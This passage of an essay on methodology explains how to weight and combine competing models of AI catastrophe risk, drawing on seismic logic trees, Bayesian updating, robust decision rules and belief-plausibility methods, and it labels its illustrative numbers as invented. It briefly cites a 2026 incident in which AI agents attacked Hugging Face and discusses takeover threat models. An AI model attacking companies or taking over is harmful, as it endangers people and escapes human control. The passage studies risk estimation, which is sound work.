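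The outside-view arguments also affect the estimate in different ways. The analogy with a new species that displaces humans suggests a probability of catastrophe. The poor record of past predictions of disaster is mainly a reason to trust the causal model less, so it should lower that model's weight. The analyst would then still have to estimate r in the formula above, the risk if the causal model is wrong.

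Choosing weights by intuition is common. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, gathers dozens of types of past events that an AI disaster might resemble and takes a weighted average of the risks they imply, after intuitively reducing the weight of some. The summary also gives the lowest and highest figures, so readers can see how widely the estimates vary.

### What a weight measures

Seismologists, who weight the branches of their logic trees in the same way, have argued since 2005 about what those weights mean, according to OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, a guide to hazard software. They broadly agree that the branches must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* casts doubt on whether a real tree can meet both requirements.

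One objection to treating the weights as probabilities is that every model simplifies, so none has any probability of being true. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this is a problem only for people who take a branch to mean that its model is "true". Ord and colleagues ask instead whether a model is *adequate*, meaning that it predicts the relevant features precisely enough for the purpose. In their climate example, a model that predicts only global temperature may be adequate for some questions, but not for how emissions will affect future people's lives, which depends on local temperature and rainfall. Carlsmith's chain might likewise deserve half the weight for estimating how large the risk is, and much less for predicting what a restriction on AI would do.

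Two models can both be adequate, which breaks the rule that the weights add up to 1. An organiser can avoid this by asking which of the listed structures is the *most* adequate, with "none of these" as an option.

Experts also need to know what to assume when they fill in each structure. In the example above, the 70 per cent is the risk *if* survival requires several things to go right. An expert who fills in Carlsmith's form with their overall beliefs has already allowed for the chance that the form is wrong, so averaging their estimate with those from other structures would count that doubt twice.

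Sometimes two structures are two ways of asking about the same belief. For example, Soares's answers to Carlsmith's three-step and six-step forms gave totals of 77 and 69 per cent. Averaging the totals treats the forms as two imperfect measurements of what Soares thinks, so the weights should reflect how well each form draws out a belief, not which account of the world is right.

### Where the weights could come from

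**Expert judgement.** Each expert could divide 100 points among the listed structures and "none of these", then fill in every structure. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, which reviews 67 estimates across 13 kinds of hazard, finds no single best method but recommends that researchers use structured elicitation more widely.

The organisers should keep each expert's weights together with that expert's risks. Suppose one expert gives the catastrophe chain a weight of 0.9 and a risk of 2 per cent, and the survival chain 0.1 and 40 per cent. Another gives the catastrophe chain 0.2 and 10 per cent, and the survival chain 0.8 and 90 per cent. Their totals are 5.8 and 74 per cent, which average 39.9. Averaging the weights and the risks separately before multiplying gives 32.6, because it ignores that the expert who gives the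 survival chain more weight also gives it a higher risk.

**Track record.** Weather forecasters can check every day which of their models predicted best. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach for AI risk. They describe *Bayesian model averaging*, which weights each model by the probability that it is the best predictor. Climate scientists and epidemiologists also use this method, and in weather forecasting it has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than an unweighted set of models. But they accept that nobody can test models of AI catastrophe this way, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Ord and colleagues suggest partly testing a model by checking its predictions about smaller, more common disasters. This helps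 only if small disasters have the same causes as large ones, which people who expect a sudden takeover deny.

**Updating on evidence.** After seeing evidence E, an analyst can revise the weights by Bayes' rule:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × P(E | Mᵢ) / [w₁ × P(E | M₁) + … + wₙ × P(E | Mₙ)]

Only the ratios between the values of P(E | Mᵢ) affect the result. If the structures give the same probability to everything that has happened so far, the weights do not change. The catastrophe chain and the survival chain differ mainly about what follows a very serious failure, and no such failure has happened.

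A structure alone doesn't assign a probability to the evidence, because that depends on the numbers the experts put into it. An expert surprised by an accident can keep the structure and raise one of its numbers. For evidence to count against the structure itself, the experts need to write down beforehand what they would expect to see if the structure were right.

### An illustration with the events of 2026

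AI agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and there were also pauses in training and responses from governments that year. The calculation below shows how an analyst might use such events to revise the three weights. All its probabilities are invented.

I assume that people who favour the catastrophe chain expect small failures to come early and provoke a strong response, as Carlsmith does. I also assume that people who favour the survival chain expect society to waste its warnings, as Soares does, and that people who favour the sceptical model expect few serious failures and routine corrections.

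| | Catastrophe chain | Survival chain | Sceptical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack a company | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Developers then pause some training | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Governments then respond without binding limits | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| All three happen | 24% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Old weight | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| New weight | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The average risk falls from 16.7 to 15.4 per cent, a small change for an eventful year. But a supporter of the survival chain may object to the second row, because a short pause followed by a return to business as usual is what one would expect of people who waste their warnings. Raising that 30 per cent to 60 gives the survival chain a weight of 0.30 and increases the average to 23.6 per cent. So whether the year was reassuring or alarming depends on a single judgement about one event. The third row has the same weakness, since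 people may disagree about whether a particular agreement or law counts as a limit.

The attack also caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth condition. Soares and Carlsmith disagree mainly about whether people would recover from damage on that scale, and both could have expected a smaller incident first.

Jackson and colleagues report general agreement at their workshop that new evidence, not just a scheduled date, should trigger an update. Their examples include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, and the failure of a central assumption. They also want modellers to record each assumption and the evidence for it. Such a record would have settled in advance how to interpret a pause.

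### Double counting, and an average that nobody believes

The number of versions of each idea that people have written down can easily distort a model average. Equal weights on the three structures in the example give an average of 25.2 per cent. Adding Carlsmith's three-step version as a fourth model, at 4.6 per cent, lowers it to 20, and adding two more survival chains at 70 per cent instead would raise it to 43.1, though none of these additions contains new evidence about AI.

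This example shows that equal weights are not a neutral choice, even for someone with no reason to prefer one structure, because the answer they give depends on how the analyst divides up the list. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on a philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI, discusses a related problem. It warns about the limitations of "linear" models of risk and considers what follows if one has no reason to favour any possibility.

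One remedy is to weight families of models first and then divide each family's weight among its members. Carlsmith's two versions would share 0.5 between them. A similar correction exists for experts who think alike. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tests it on simulated estimates, from two groups of experts, of the probability that a pump will fail during a flood. Weighting every expert equally gives 35 per cent. The method allows for how closely experts in the same group agree, which makes the groups' influence more equal and lowers the estimate. But somebody has to decide which experts or models belong together, and the survival chain and an argument about racing between firms might count as one family or two.

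Another objection is that the average describes nobody's view, since no one in the example puts the risk at 16.7 per cent. As *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes, Field's survey found two opposed camps of experts, and published estimates run from zero to almost 100 per cent. The paper therefore makes no prediction and sets out illustrative scenarios side by side. It associates one of them with Yann LeCun and puts it at less than 0.01 per cent.

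This is a good objection to reporting the average as what experts think, but a weaker one to using the average to make a decision. A funder who is unsure which camp is right faces a risk somewhere between the two camps' estimates, like the house buyer who doesn't know which electrician did the wiring. The funder should also know that the 16.7 per cent comes mostly from a one-in-five chance of a very dangerous world, because that affects which research is worth paying for.

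### Choosing an action before settling the weights

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, partly because different models suit different questions, and they think disagreement between models helps show which assumptions matter. They also argue that agreement on how to rank interventions may matter more than accurate totals. If every structure ranks the same measure first, the funder can choose it without weighting the structures.

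The structures may not agree, as in this invented comparison of three measures:

| Risk of catastrophe | No action | Alignment research | Restrictions on AI development | Resilience to accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe chain | 5% | 3% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Survival chain | 70% | 66% | 50% | 63% |
| Sceptical model | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Average, weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 16.7% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 14.7% |

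Each structure ranks a different measure first. In the sceptical model restrictions double the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect. Averaged across the structures, though, restrictions reduce the risk most, and this holds whenever the survival chain has more than about 0.05 of the weight, however the analyst divides the rest. Moving 0.1 of the weight to the sceptical model, which cut the total risk from 16.7 to 9.7 per cent, doesn't change the choice of measure. An analyst who works out this break-even point can ask the experts whether the survival chain deserves at least 0.05, which is easier to answer than whether it deserves 0.1 or 0.2.

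A sceptic also has grounds to object to the break-even point. A structure that few people find convincing can decide the policy if it predicts a bad enough outcome, and anyone can propose an alarming structure. Experts probably cannot tell a weight of 3 per cent from one of 7.

*Robust* methods look for actions that do acceptably well across all the structures, without relying on one set of weights. Kutej and Rass list several for cases of severe uncertainty, although their review concentrates on methods that risk managers commonly use. Different rules for what counts as robust can give different answers. Only resilience lowers the risk in every row of the table, so a government that insists on that would choose it. Another rule, *minimax regret*, selects the action whose largest shortfall from the best available action, across all the structures, is smallest. Restrictions win by this rule,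 with a worst shortfall of 0.7 points, against 13 for resilience and 16 for alignment research. The table also leaves out money and freedom, which are central to Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to restrictions.

An intermediate method uses a range of weights. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of managing an invasive species, asked an expert to compare outcomes and found every set of weights consistent with the answers. Those weights were on the goals of the decision, but the same method works for structures. Suppose the survival chain's weight could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 and the sceptical model's from 0.2 to 0.4, with the rest on the catastrophe chain. The average is linear in the weights, so the analyst needs to check only the four extreme combinations, which give a total between 9.7 and 23.6 per cent.

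### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes not reducing everything to a probability. Lohn imagines that you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Your *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of only one side with a star. Its *Plausibility* is 4/6, because you have ruled out only the two blank sides. The gap between these numbers measures how much you don't know.

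An expert can describe a view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The Belief in catastrophe is the first number, its Plausibility is the first plus the third, and Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two. A probability of 25 per cent might come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], given by someone who feels fully informed, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], given by someone who knows almost nothing. Two experts with the same small Belief in catastrophe can report probabilities 250 times apart if one of them has much stronger evidence that it won't happen.

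Combining experts is harder. Take two independent experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe:

| What the rest of each expert's certainty means | Rule for combining them | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |

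When the two experts contradict each other, as they do in 29 per cent of cases, Yager's rule counts the case as ignorance, while Dempster's discards it and scales up the rest. Both rules assume that the experts have separate evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which gives something closer to an average.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give varied and sometimes paradoxical results, and that analysts have less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. The main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who often criticises these methods, accepts that they suit the way people summarise evidence.

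The method works well for the residual. If an analyst treats the earlier average as certainty and the 0.2 of weight on unlisted structures as ignorance, the triplet is [0.133, 0.667, 0.2]. The Belief in catastrophe is then 13.3 per cent and its Plausibility 33.3 per cent, the same range as before, without any guess about r. The method is less useful for a dispute over structure, because asking the security researcher and the political scientist from the earlier example for their three numbers wouldn't show that they disagree about regulation.

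### One adjustable model instead of several

For studies of a single site, seismologists have traditionally chosen several published models of ground shaking and weighted them by how well each seemed to apply to the region. *Construction of a Ground-Motion Logic Tree through Host-to-Target Region Adjustments* (2022) calls that applicability "vaguely defined" and reports that seismologists are rapidly abandoning the practice in favor of a *backbone*, a single model that they adjust up or down to cover the plausible range. However, New Zealand's 2022 national hazard model still weighted nine ground-motion models by structured expert elicitation.

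Douglas, in *Capturing geographically varying uncertainty in earthquake ground motion models*, develops a backbone ground-motion model for Europe, with scale factors for regional differences. Where there are no local recordings, the branch weights represent a large uncertainty, and new local data change them. Each weight applies to an adjustment of known size, so it is clear which adjustments a new recording supports or counts against.

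Part of the dispute between Soares and Carlsmith can be expressed as a disagreement about s, the chance that humanity survives when at least one of Soares's three conditions fails. Setting s to zero gives the pure survival chain, and raising it to about 94 per cent gives Carlsmith's total. The weighted average of 16.7 per cent corresponds to an s of about 79 per cent. Organisers could ask every expert how often humanity would survive a serious failure, perhaps separately for each of the three conditions. Experts can give reasons for their answers, and future accidents would provide more direct evidence about s than about how much weight a model should get.
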